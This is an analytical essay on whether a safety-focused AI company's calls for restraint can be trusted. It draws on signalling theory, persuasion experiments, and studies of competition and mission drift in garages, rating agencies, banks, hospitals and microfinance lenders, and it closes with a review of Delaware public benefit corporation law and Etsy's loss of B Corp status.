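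Anthropic would be both Baptist and bootlegger if it lobbied for limits that helped its business. The company could still be sincere and the limits a good idea, just as the Baptists may be right about alcohol whoever profits from the law. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle notes that scholars have used his theory to explain matters as different as antitrust law and the North American free trade agreement. A pattern this common cannot be strong evidence against any one supporter. The theory does predict the form a rule will take, because the commercial supporter will push for the version that is most profitable for it.

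A call to cap the training of new models gives the most obvious reason to suspect a market leader of self-interest. Under a cap, the leader could keep selling the best existing model, save the cost of training a better one, and hold its position for as long as the cap lasted. If it delayed training alone, rivals could overtake it. But a cap would benefit Anthropic less than this suggests, because it has little lead over OpenAI to preserve and needs growing sales to pay for its computing power. A company that is behind can also be suspected of self-interest, because it could use a pause to catch up. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

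Outsiders can therefore learn more from the specific rules a company supports than from its general call for regulation, since even DuPont and Philip Morris called for regulation of their own products. An exemption for small developers would remove much of the advantage that Salop and Scheffman describe. A limit set just below the company's own next model would be even more persuasive, because it would restrict that company first.

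### How far belief should move

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes it possible to compare these signals. The numbers here are invented for illustration. An outsider starts with a 50% belief that a company is sincere about safety. Sincere companies call for an industry-wide limit with probability 0.8, and self-interested ones with probability 0.6, because such a limit might suit them too. When the company makes the call, the outsider's belief becomes

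(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%

Suppose the company takes a costly step alone, such as holding back a model that it could have sold. If sincere companies do this with probability 0.4 and self-interested ones with probability 0.05, the same formula gives an 89% probability that the company is sincere. The step is persuasive, even though most sincere companies never take it, because self-interested companies take it so rarely.

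| What the company does | Probability if sincere | Probability if self-interested | Belief in its sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for an industry-wide limit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Takes a costly step alone | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% |
| Takes the same step, which has a hidden benefit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Does not take the costly step | 0.6 | 0.95 | 39% |

A hidden benefit weakens the inference because it gives self-interested companies a reason to take the step too. If the benefit raises the probability that they take it from 0.05 to 0.2, belief in the company's sincerity rises only to 67%. Even a possible benefit weakens the inference. An outsider who thinks the benefit has an even chance of existing would put the probability for self-interested companies at 0.125, halfway between the two figures, and would end up at 76%.

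Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is a case of this kind. The company gave up sales but gained a great deal of publicity for how powerful its model was. People who think the publicity was worth more than the lost sales should hardly change their opinion of Anthropic, while people who think it was worth little should change theirs a lot. Both groups can be reasoning correctly. An estimate of what the decision cost Anthropic might settle their disagreement, but more argument about the company's character will not.

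An outsider's conclusion also depends on their initial belief. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance the company is sincere reaches only 13% after the call for a limit, and 47% after the costly step. A second step of the same kind would raise this to about 88%, but only if the two steps are independent. Two decisions that both brought good publicity are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

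### Experiments on self-interest and hypocrisy

Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a respected public official discussed the courts. When the criminal argued for more lenient courts, opinion moved slightly against him. When he argued for tougher courts, which would be bad for him, he was about as persuasive as the official.

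*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, published the same year, that separated two reasons for distrust. Participants read about a western town whose main employer was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of quick and expensive changes to how the company disposed of its waste. Some participants learned that he had worked for industrial interests, and others that he had worked for environmental ones. In some versions he spoke to the company's workers, and in others to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

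Participants thought that a lawyer with an environmental background was sincere but that his background had slanted his view of the facts, which Wood calls "knowledge bias". When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants suspected him of "reporting bias", or saying things he might not believe. Either suspicion made him less persuasive than a lawyer who contradicted his own background or his audience's views.

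This distinction separates two groups of Anthropic's critics. Some think its leaders exaggerate the dangers to help the business, which is a charge of reporting bias. Others accept that the leaders are sincere but argue that a company founded by people worried about AI will tend to overestimate the danger. A costly signal, such as giving up sales, addresses only the first criticism. It can prove that a chief executive believes a model is dangerous, but only testing the model can show whether it is.

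The audience for a call for restraint also affects how credible it seems. Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down about two months before he asked investors to buy shares. Investors usually want growth, so the call risked putting them off, which makes it seem more credible. It would seem less credible if investors took the warning as a sign of how valuable the technology was.

Wood lists several experiments in which speakers who defied expectations seemed more honest and changed more minds, but also some that did not find the predicted effect. In one of these, a speaker who said what everyone expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom people had no expectations. Wood also predicted that surprise would stop helping when the message was very far from what listeners already believed, because they would rather think the speaker biased than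 accept that the facts were so different. If she was right, a warning about human extinction could fail to persuade people who find the idea absurd, no matter who gives it or what they stand to lose by giving it.

A company that warns about AI while building it has another problem, similar to that of a climate researcher who flies a lot. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports two large online surveys in which each participant was given one of 18 short descriptions of a researcher who offered advice on saving energy. Participants found researchers with large carbon footprints much less credible than those with small ones, and said they were less inclined to follow their advice. This was true whether or not participants thought climate change was important.

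The same team later asked whether a researcher's footprint also affected support for public policy, which is closer to a company's call for regulation. Indiana University's *Study shows individual climate action boosts systemic change* (2019) reports that 3,600 participants each read one of six policy proposals. Support was lower when the researcher who proposed the policy had a large footprint. A second study found that most of the damage to credibility disappeared if the researcher had since reduced the footprint. This is encouraging for a company in Anthropic's position, since it suggests that people give others credit for changing their conduct despite their past behavior.

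However, participants were not good at judging which conduct mattered. *No One's Perfect*, the researchers' later account in Behavioral Scientist, reports that people cared more about a researcher's home energy use than about flying, although flying adds far more to a researcher's footprint. People may judge AI companies similarly, giving more credit for a sacrifice they can easily picture, such as refusing a contract, than for one that reduces the danger more, such as better protecting a model from theft.

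In 2017, Jillian Jordan and three co-authors proposed that hypocrisy provokes so much anger because people who condemn a bad act imply that they don't commit it themselves, which makes a hypocrite's condemnation a false signal. In five studies, they found that condemning an act persuaded people of the speaker's good conduct better than a direct claim to behave well. Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied about their own behaviour. But they did not judge "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act and admitted to doing it, badly. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not help.

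Anthropic has some of this protection because its leaders openly admit that they build a technology they think is dangerous. But an admission protects a company only on the points it covers. Someone who hears that Anthropic builds dangerous technology carefully, and later finds a case where it was careless, has been misled about the quality the company praised in itself.

### From speakers to companies

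All of these experiments concern individuals, and a company's past sacrifices become outdated as evidence faster than a person's. A person's character probably hasn't changed much since the sacrifice, but a company's sacrifice is evidence about the people who ran it at the time. Most of Anthropic's present staff and shareholders had no part in its early decisions. An outsider should therefore give more weight to what Anthropic has done since it became a leader than to what it did as a small laboratory, when it had much less to lose.

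The models and the experiments also suit different audiences. Participants in the experiments read a short text and answered questions about it straight away, which is roughly how most people encounter a news story about an AI company. In the climate studies, they reported what they intended to do, which may not be what they would do. Governments and rival companies can take months to decide whether to believe a company, and can employ people to work out what a proposed rule would cost each company. The economic models probably describe governments and rivals better, while the experiments are a better guide to the public.

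Polls from 2026 offer evidence of what the public thinks of AI companies' warnings, though it is less direct than an experiment's. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 American adults open-ended questions in March and April and recorded their spoken answers. In one question, it told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. Respondents from both parties praised Anthropic, and some took the blacklisting as proof that the company had been right. One woman said the refusal had made her "more positive about them than any of the others".

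Respondents praised Anthropic's refusal, which is how people ought to react to a costly signal. But the question itself told them about both the sacrifice and the punishment, and most respondents knew too little about the individual AI companies to tell them apart. Few people will credit a company for a sacrifice they have never heard of. The refusal was also about surveillance and weapons, so the praise does not show that people would believe Anthropic if it said that all AI companies should slow down.

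In the same poll, Slingshot Strategies quoted Musk's statement that AI is a fundamental risk to human civilisation and asked people whether they trusted him to manage the risk. His warning impressed many of them, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk, and several pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about. The contrast with Anthropic fits the theory, since Musk gave up nothing by issuing his warning. The support is weak, though, because the poll also found that people's opinions of his AI company depended mainly on what they already thought of him.

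Many people seem to believe the warning but distrust the person who gives it. In an August 2023 poll listed by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, 72% of voters wanted AI development to slow down and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Attitudes have not softened since. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that views of AI and the speed of its progress lean negative, even among younger adults. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found low trust in AI and more concern than excitement. Gallup reported that trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year among Republicans, who were still the most trusting political group.

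An AI company that asks for restraint is thus telling most Americans something they already believe, so their agreement does not show that they trust it. A market leader could lose all its credibility without reducing public support for limits on AI. Its credibility would matter more when it asked people to accept its own judgement, for instance that a particular model was safe to release. Asking for government limits instead does not avoid the problem of trust. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, majorities in every age group and education level doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use.

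## Measured effects of competition on conduct and mission

Opinion polls about AI companies cannot show whether competition makes a company behave worse, and the AI market is too young to provide much evidence. But economists have studied older industries for decades and have measured what happened to standards when rivals arrived, when profits were secure, and when charities began to depend on investors.

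### When rivals lower standards

Experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers defined competition and moral behaviour differently. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore invited research teams from around the world to design their own online experiments. Forty-five teams did so, and Huber and colleagues randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the experiments, about 400 to each. In every experiment, some participants competed and the rest did not.

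In one design, people earned 10 pence for each puzzle they said they had solved, and those in the competing group got another 70 pence if they reported more than a random opponent. The team measured how much people exaggerated. In another design, members of the competing group tried to win £10 by positioning sliders on a screen faster than 24 other people. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

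Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations, which is less than half of what psychologists usually call a small effect. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the competitor would behave worse about 52% of the time. Results differed between designs by far more than chance would produce. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that the teams themselves rated most highly gave no clear evidence of harm.

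Participants were competing with strangers for small sums, so the results are weak evidence about how executives behave with careers and fortunes at stake. They are evidence against the idea that competition corrupts people in general. Whether competition lowers standards probably depends on what it rewards.

Competition in vehicle emissions testing rewards garages for passing cars that should fail. New York State licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the price, so they cannot compete on price. Many customers just want a pass, and a garage that gives them one may win their repair business, which is worth far more than the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. It then analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 to see whether cars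 passed more often at garages with more rivals within 0.2 miles.

In the simplest comparison, each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars fail, so one more rival turns about one in a hundred failures into a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect. The table gives estimates that also adjust for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

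| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Garages open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |

The best evidence of cheating is that competition between garages raised pass rates for older cars but had almost no effect on those for newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults before the test, but this also resets the car's internal self-checks. The state allowed two incomplete self-checks on an older car and only one on a newer car, so cheating was much easier with older cars. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to shop around, so garages had no need to be lenient with them.

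Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates fell where there were more garages nearby. This suggests that areas with more garages differ in some way the analysis missed, but a difference that lowers pass rates would hide leniency at ordinary garages rather than create it.

Each nearby rival raised the pass rate at new garages about four times as much as at established ones, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the "race to the bottom". Their figures also suggest that new garages started out stricter and became lenient faster as rivals were added, which is roughly what critics fear of a safety-focused developer. With no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established one's, so it would need more than four rivals to become the more lenient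 of the two. The average garage had 1.6.

### Reputation under pressure

Credit rating agencies depend on their reputations much more than a corner garage does, so they are a closer parallel to a leading AI company. An agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the rating, but the borrower usually pays for it and wants it to be high. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of the corporate bond ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

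*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which the rating agency Fitch grew faster with those in which it grew more slowly. Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. In one version of the analysis, companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated "investment grade" when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

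Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that a good reputation is worth protecting only if it will bring in profits later. Accurate ratings cost an agency money and annoy its customers now, so if a new rival is going to take part of the future profits, the agency has less reason to rate accurately. They think it less likely that borrowers were shopping around for the most lenient agency, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the borrower pays. They also checked whether defaults were harder to predict in the industries where Fitch had grown, and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted them at least as well there as elsewhere.

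*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputes this result. It found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for hidden differences between industries. If this finding is right, competition did not inflate ratings, and the weaker prediction of defaults needs another explanation. The evidence from government debt ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. It also reports that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

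Competition can even improve this kind of work. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which it had good effects on stock analysts, and another study in which ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered the market. They point out that stock analysts make short-term predictions, so everyone soon learns who was right, and that the investors who use the forecasts pay for them indirectly. A bond, by contrast, may not mature for ten or twenty years, and the rated company pays the agency.

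Customers discover within days whether a model writes good code, but they may never learn whether the company tested it properly for dangerous abilities, because the accidents that would expose poor testing are rare. Competition should therefore improve the safety that customers notice, such as preventing a model from leaking their data or deleting their files, and put the most pressure on companies to cut back on safety work that customers cannot see.

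*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that a market of many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by retreating into niches, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. A developer whose customers want a cautious supplier has such a niche. But frontier AI has only a handful of companies, which compete for many of the same customers, and people are unlikely to react emotionally to a safety test that is shortened by a week.

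### Banks with something to lose

Competition can wear down standards, so a secure market position might help maintain them. The best-known evidence comes from banking. When the law limits how many banks can open, a bank's charter, or licence, is valuable because the bank can expect higher profits than it would earn in an open market. A bank that fails loses its charter, so a valuable charter gives it a reason to avoid risk. Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) uses this incentive to explain why American banks ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s, after decades in which government deposit insurance had seemed to work well.

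Deposit insurance encourages banks to take risks because the insurer bears part of the loss. Suppose a bank's owners have $5 million at stake, and a risky loan has an even chance of gaining $8 million or losing $12 million. The loan loses $2 million on average. But if it goes wrong, the owners lose only their $5 million and the insurer covers the rest, so they gain $1.5 million on average. If failure also costs them a charter worth $10 million, they lose $3.5 million on average and turn the loan down. Keeley argued that as competition made charters less valuable, more such loans became attractive.

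Keeley (1988), an earlier version of the same paper, describes a sample of 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley estimated charter value by dividing the market value of a bank's assets by their value in its accounts. Furlong and Kwan (2006) report in *Sources of Bank Charter Value* that this ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. The ratio also tended to fall when a state let banks open branches more freely within its borders, which supports the idea that competition caused the decline. Banks with higher ratios held more capital against losses and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer.

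Good management may give a bank both a high market value and low risk, so the link between them is weaker evidence than the effect of the branching laws. Later events also make the protection look less reliable. Furlong and Kwan found that charter values rebounded after 1990 and were positive at virtually every listed bank holding company in their sample by December 2003. Within five years, several of the largest American banks needed a government rescue. One likely reason is that many bankers did not think their mortgage investments were dangerous. A valuable charter discourages only the risks that managers recognise, and AI developers often disagree about which risks are real.

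When things go wrong at an AI company, the public bears much of the loss, as the deposit insurer does for Keeley's banks. This similarity is important because how careful a company is then depends a good deal on what it stands to lose itself, as the economic models also suggest.

### Whether non-profits spend market power on the mission

Secure profits could also pay for good works. This is part of the case for a safety-focused developer leading the market, since a leader has more money and computing power for safety research. American hospitals offer a fairly direct test of the idea. Many are non-profits, which pay little tax and in return must benefit their communities, often by treating patients who cannot pay.

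Hospitals that merge face fewer rivals and can charge more. *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits* (Capps, Carlton and David, 2020) used detailed data from California and found no evidence that non-profit hospitals were more likely than for-profit ones to respond to greater market power with more charity care or more unprofitable services. The paper was testing the argument that competition authorities should be more tolerant of mergers between non-profit hospitals because these hospitals will spend the extra income on the poor. Both kinds of hospital raise prices similarly after gaining market power, according to *Nonprofit Hospitals and Antitrust*, a summary from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

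Non-profit hospitals did no better than for-profit ones in how they changed when they gained power. They might still treat more poor patients on average, and one state's hospitals may not represent the country's. But the result bears on the argument for tolerating mergers, and on the similar argument for wanting a careful company in the lead, because both depend on what an organisation does with additional power.

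In 2000 the economist Mark Duggan reached a harsher conclusion about California's policy, begun in the 1990s, of paying hospitals extra if they treated a large share of poor patients. Private non-profit hospitals responded to the money just as for-profit ones did, by taking the profitable poor patients from public hospitals, and they used much of the new revenue to build up their financial assets. In 2002 Duggan reported that non-profits responded more strongly to the payments where more of the nearby hospitals were for-profit. The for-profit hospitals seem to have pulled the non-profits toward their own behavior, whereas Amodei expects a careful company to improve its rivals' conduct.

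Duggan, Atul Gupta, Emilie Jackson and Zachary Templeton later studied 258 public hospitals that passed into private control between 2000 and 2018. The hospitals became more profitable, partly by cutting staff. They also admitted fewer patients covered by Medicaid, the government insurance for people on low incomes, which generally pays hospitals less than private insurers do. Public hospitals that are sold are often in financial difficulty, and some might otherwise have closed, so the fall in Medicaid admissions does not prove that privatisation left poor patients worse off.

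Hospitals may be too pessimistic a guide to Anthropic. Many doctors and nurses would do much the same job in either kind of hospital, whereas many of Anthropic's early employees joined because they were worried about AI, and its founders still have a strong say in how it is run. Even so, the studies suggest checking whether the share of a company's staff and computing power that goes to safety research rises once it can afford more. This is a better test than total spending on safety, which will rise in any company that grows tenfold.

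### Small loans and large investors

Mission drift occurs when an organisation's conduct gradually moves away from its stated purpose, usually towards revenue. Researchers have looked for it most thoroughly in microfinance, which provides small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many microfinance lenders began as charities, found that donations could not pay for the growth they wanted, and turned to investors, as OpenAI did.

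The most disputed case is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a charity in 1990, became a for-profit company in 2000 and obtained a banking licence in 2006. In April 2007 its owners, who had originally invested about $6 million, sold about 30% of the shares to the public for more than $400 million. The price reflected the bank's very high profits, which came from charging its borrowers, mostly poor women, more than 80% interest a year. Muhammad Yunus, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize the year before for his work on microcredit, accused the bank of becoming the kind of moneylender that microcredit was supposed to replace.

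The bank's defenders replied that profits had paid for growth. Compartamos had about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 and more than 600,000 by the end of 2006, far more than donors would have supported. Non-profit and public bodies also owned about two-thirds of the company before the sale, so a large part of the proceeds could go back into development work. Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman later tested the bank's loans, which carried interest rates of about 110%, in a randomised trial in northern Mexico. They found little evidence that the loans harmed borrowers on average or transformed anyone's life.

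Compartamos charged high rates before the share sale, so the sale itself cannot have caused them, although the hope of a profitable sale may have given the owners a reason to keep them high. The case also shows how hard it can be to tell mission drift from success. An organisation trying to reach as many poor people as possible and one trying to make as much money as possible would both have expanded quickly, but they would have differed over how soon to lower the price. The same difficulty arises with a safety-focused AI developer that says it must stay at the frontier.

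One famous case cannot show whether a whole industry drifted. In a 2010 study, Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm looked for drift in 11 years of data on microfinance lenders in many countries. They mainly measured average loan size, because poorer people borrow less and small loans cost more to make relative to their size. A $40 cost to arrange and collect a loan is 20% of a $200 loan but only 2% of a $2,000 one. A lender under pressure can therefore improve its accounts by moving to better-off clients.

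Mersland and Strøm found that average loan size had not risen across the industry, and that lenders had not shifted towards city customers or towards lending to individuals instead of groups. But lenders whose profits per client rose tended to make larger loans, as did those whose costs rose. They concluded that lenders should concentrate on keeping costs down. Loan size is an imperfect measure, since poor clients who do well also come back for larger loans. But if the finding about costs also applies to AI companies, Anthropic's large computing costs may be a greater threat to its mission than its profits are.

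In 2017, Bert D'Espallier and three co-authors studied charities that had become banks or other shareholder-owned lenders. Average loans grew considerably after the change, which looks like mission drift, but the lenders also became cheaper to run and the interest clients paid fell. The change would count as a loss if the mission is to reach the very poorest, but it might count as progress if the mission is to offer affordable credit.

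A 2013 paper by D'Espallier, Marek Hudon and Ariane Szafarz compared lenders with and without subsidies. How unsubsidized lenders made up for the missing money varied by region. In Africa and Asia they charged more, in Eastern Europe and Central Asia they lent to less poor clients, and in Latin America they lent to a smaller proportion of women. A researcher who tracked only one of these measures would have missed the drift in the other regions. An AI company under financial pressure could likewise keep its published safety policy unchanged while shortening its tests or giving its safety researchers less computing power.

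### Competition, market share and investors' money

The studies measured at least three conditions that people often group together as "market pressure" or "market power" but that can occur separately: strong competition, a large market share, and a change in who supplies the money.

A company with a large market share still faces strong competition if its customers can easily leave. In 2007 Moody's and S&P still issued about two-thirds of the ratings in a typical industry. Moody's revenue had grown almost fivefold in ten years, though much of the rating industry's growth came from complex mortgage products rather than the corporate bonds that Becker and Milbourn studied. Both agencies were also famous, yet competition from Fitch may have weakened their standards.

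A large market share encourages prudence only if the company can be prudent without losing it. A bank that turned down a doubtful loan in 1965 lost the profit on that loan but its charter kept its value, whereas an AI company that holds back a model may lose its lead. Suppose the lead adds $30 billion a year to the company's profits (an invented figure) and its rivals are four months behind. If the company stopped improving its models, the lead would bring in roughly another $10 billion before it disappeared. That is less than 1% of a market value of $1.5 trillion, so shareholders who pay that price are mostly paying for models the company has yet to build.

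The source of an organization's money can change while its competition stays the same. A town's only hospital can pass from public to private ownership, and a microfinance charity can take on investors while it is still the only lender in the village. A longer lead over rivals would not remove pressure from owners or investors.

A leading AI company whose rivals are only months behind faces strong competition, whatever its market share. The evidence from garages and rating agencies therefore applies to Anthropic better than the evidence from protected banks. Anthropic's great value should still make it careful about accidents that people would quickly trace to it, such as the theft of a model, but should deter it much less from releasing each model slightly too early.

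The evidence from microfinance applies less closely to Anthropic. Anthropic took investors' money from the start, so its share sale changed the kind of investor it answers to and did not turn a charity into a business. OpenAI's history is closer to that of the microfinance charities that became banks.

The two pressures also call for different remedies. Common rules that outsiders can check should help against competitive pressure, as the stricter test for newer cars apparently did in New York. They would help less against investors who want faster growth than the mission allows. Resisting those investors depends more on who has the legal power to refuse them.

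## What benefit corporation status has and has not protected

Anthropic's directors have legal grounds to refuse investors who want faster growth than the mission allows, because the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, created this form in 2013, and thousands of companies have since adopted it. Their record gives some idea of how well PBC status protects a mission once money is at stake.

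### What Delaware law requires

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each, so a board could say it had struck a balance whether it gave up $1 million or $1 billion of profit for extra safety work.

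Directors have strong protection when they make this choice. A decision satisfies their duties if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless it was so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not in itself create a conflict. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to strike the balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so a Delaware company can usually excuse that director from paying damages.

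At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress and assesses the results. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its own rules require this. An AI company could therefore report how many safety papers it published and leave out how long it tested each model.

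Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, the minimum is 2% of the shares. In a listed company, it is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November 2026, 2% of the company was worth about $32 billion, which only a few very large investors could hold. But shares worth $2 million amounted to about 22,500 shares, or roughly one in 800,000, which a single early employee might well own.

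Shareholders can sue, but that does not give them a good chance of winning. Suppose a shareholder claims that Anthropic released a model too early. If the directors had read the test results, discussed the dangers and had no conflict of interest, the shareholder would have to show that no sensible person could have agreed with their decision. Most early releases would survive such a challenge, because a board can nearly always argue that a rival was about to release something worse. The people the company might harm cannot sue under this law, because directors owe them no duty as beneficiaries of the mission. A shareholder could also sue on the grounds that the board had given the mission too much weight relative to profit.

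It has become easy for a PBC to turn back into an ordinary company. The board has to propose the change, but a simple majority shareholder vote is now enough to approve it, and in most companies the shareholders also elect the board. (At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of it.) The vote needed to become a PBC fell from 90% of the outstanding shares to two-thirds in 2015 and a simple majority in 2020, as Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) recount in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*. Dammann (2024) warns in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* that a PBC under pressure from investors can also abandon its social goals in practice while keeping the legal status.

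### The legal form and the B Corp label

People often confuse PBCs with "B Corps", partly because B Lab, a private non-profit, promoted both. *A Tall Order* (Brakman Reiser, 2026) explains that B Lab developed the benefit corporation, an older legal form closely related to the PBC, and separately certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards. B Lab licenses the "Certified B Corporation" trademark to companies that complete its assessment. A company can lose the certificate by failing B Lab's tests, whereas Delaware does not test whether a PBC does any good.

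A company can have benefit corporation status without B Lab certification, or the reverse. However, B Lab requires certified companies in Delaware to adopt the legal form eventually, and this requirement was decisive for Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods.

In 2019 Simon Parker and three co-authors reported that North American companies grew more slowly for a time after B Lab certified them, especially small and young companies. One plausible reason is that certification takes up managers' time. If so, the slowdown is weak evidence about how certification would affect a company with thousands of staff, and it does not show that the certified companies gave up profit for their missions.

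### What researchers have measured

Most research on PBCs is about whether investors will fund them. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) found 295 Delaware PBCs that raised money in 707 funding rounds between 2013 and 2019. Most of the leading investors were ordinary profit-seeking firms, such as Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. The table compares the median size of these rounds with the median for rounds that the same investment firms funded at other start-ups.

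| Stage of funding | PBCs | Other start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator (a training scheme for new companies) | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

The gap is small in the early rounds and very wide in the later ones, when investors have the most money at risk. Investors may have been limiting their exposure to an unfamiliar legal form, or the PBCs may have been in businesses that needed less capital.

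Chen and Mezzanotti later studied every PBC registered in Delaware up to the end of 2024, more than 6,000. Among start-ups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other companies. Their average round was slightly larger, at $20.3 million compared with $18.8 million. The finding on round size conflicts with the earlier result, perhaps because the newer data run five years longer and a few huge rounds can shift an average. PBCs also went public at least as often as comparable companies with the same investors.

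Investors' willingness to back public benefit corporations (PBCs) suggests that a mission does not put them off, but it could also mean that the legal form does not restrict the company. Some of Chen and Mezzanotti's other findings suggest that the mission matters to at least some investors. After a venture capital firm raised a fund with stated social aims, it was 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year. When states barred their public pension funds from weighing social goals, the PBC share of venture deals in those states fell by 0.9 percentage points, a large drop from an average of 1.2%.

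Investors' sympathy for a company's social aims can disappear. New public benefit corporation registrations peaked in 2020 and then declined, as enthusiasm for socially minded investing faded. A private company can choose investors who share its aims, as Anthropic could until November 2026, but anyone can buy shares in a listed company.

Neither study measured whether PBCs behave better. Dorff and colleagues say their data cannot show whether these companies are "purpose-washing", or using a social mission as public relations. They also cite J. Haskell Murray, who looked for the public reports that benefit corporations in four states were supposed to produce and found them for only 8% of his sample. None of the four states set a penalty for failing to report.

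Dammann addresses the question more directly by examining how firmly listed PBCs have committed themselves to their missions. The study covers all 19 that had traded on a stock market by the end of 2023, excluding those that listed by merging with a shell company, and compares their charters with those of similar ordinary companies, 359 charters in all. Some PBCs had added several clauses to protect their missions, some had added none, and most fell in between. Companies whose lawyers had more experience with PBCs added more protection, so some weak charters may reflect poor advice rather than a lack of commitment. Either way, outsiders have to read a company's charter to judge how well it has protected its mission, because they can learn very little from PBC status alone.

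### Etsy and Veeva

Etsy shows how quickly a mission can weaken when it depends on managers' goodwill. B Lab certified the company in 2012, and Etsy went public in 2015 as an ordinary Delaware corporation. By 2017 its growth had slowed and costs had risen. Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund with about 2% of the shares, called for Etsy to explore a sale. Fortune's *Etsy Might Sell Itself If a Hedge Fund Has Its Way* (2017) reported that the fund thought the shares, then trading at $11.32, could be worth $30 if the company were better run.

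On the same day, Etsy announced a quarterly loss of $421,000 and replaced chief executive Chad Dickerson with board member Josh Silverman, according to Fortune's *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%* (2017). The board had presumably decided on the change before the fund made its demands public, so poor results probably mattered at least as much as the fund did. Etsy cut more than a fifth of its staff that year.

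B Lab had given Etsy until December 2017 to become a PBC. Silverman refused, calling conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies", and gave up Etsy's B Corp certification. EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure* reproduces his announcement, in which he argued that the existing structure left Etsy enough freedom to pursue its mission. He also promised to set social goals and publish the results.

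Etsy's case shows that a company can drop a private certificate without asking its shareholders or a court. It isn't evidence that PBC status fails, because Etsy never had that status. PBC status would have let Etsy's directors accept lower profits for the sake of the mission, but shareholders who disliked that choice could still have voted them out.

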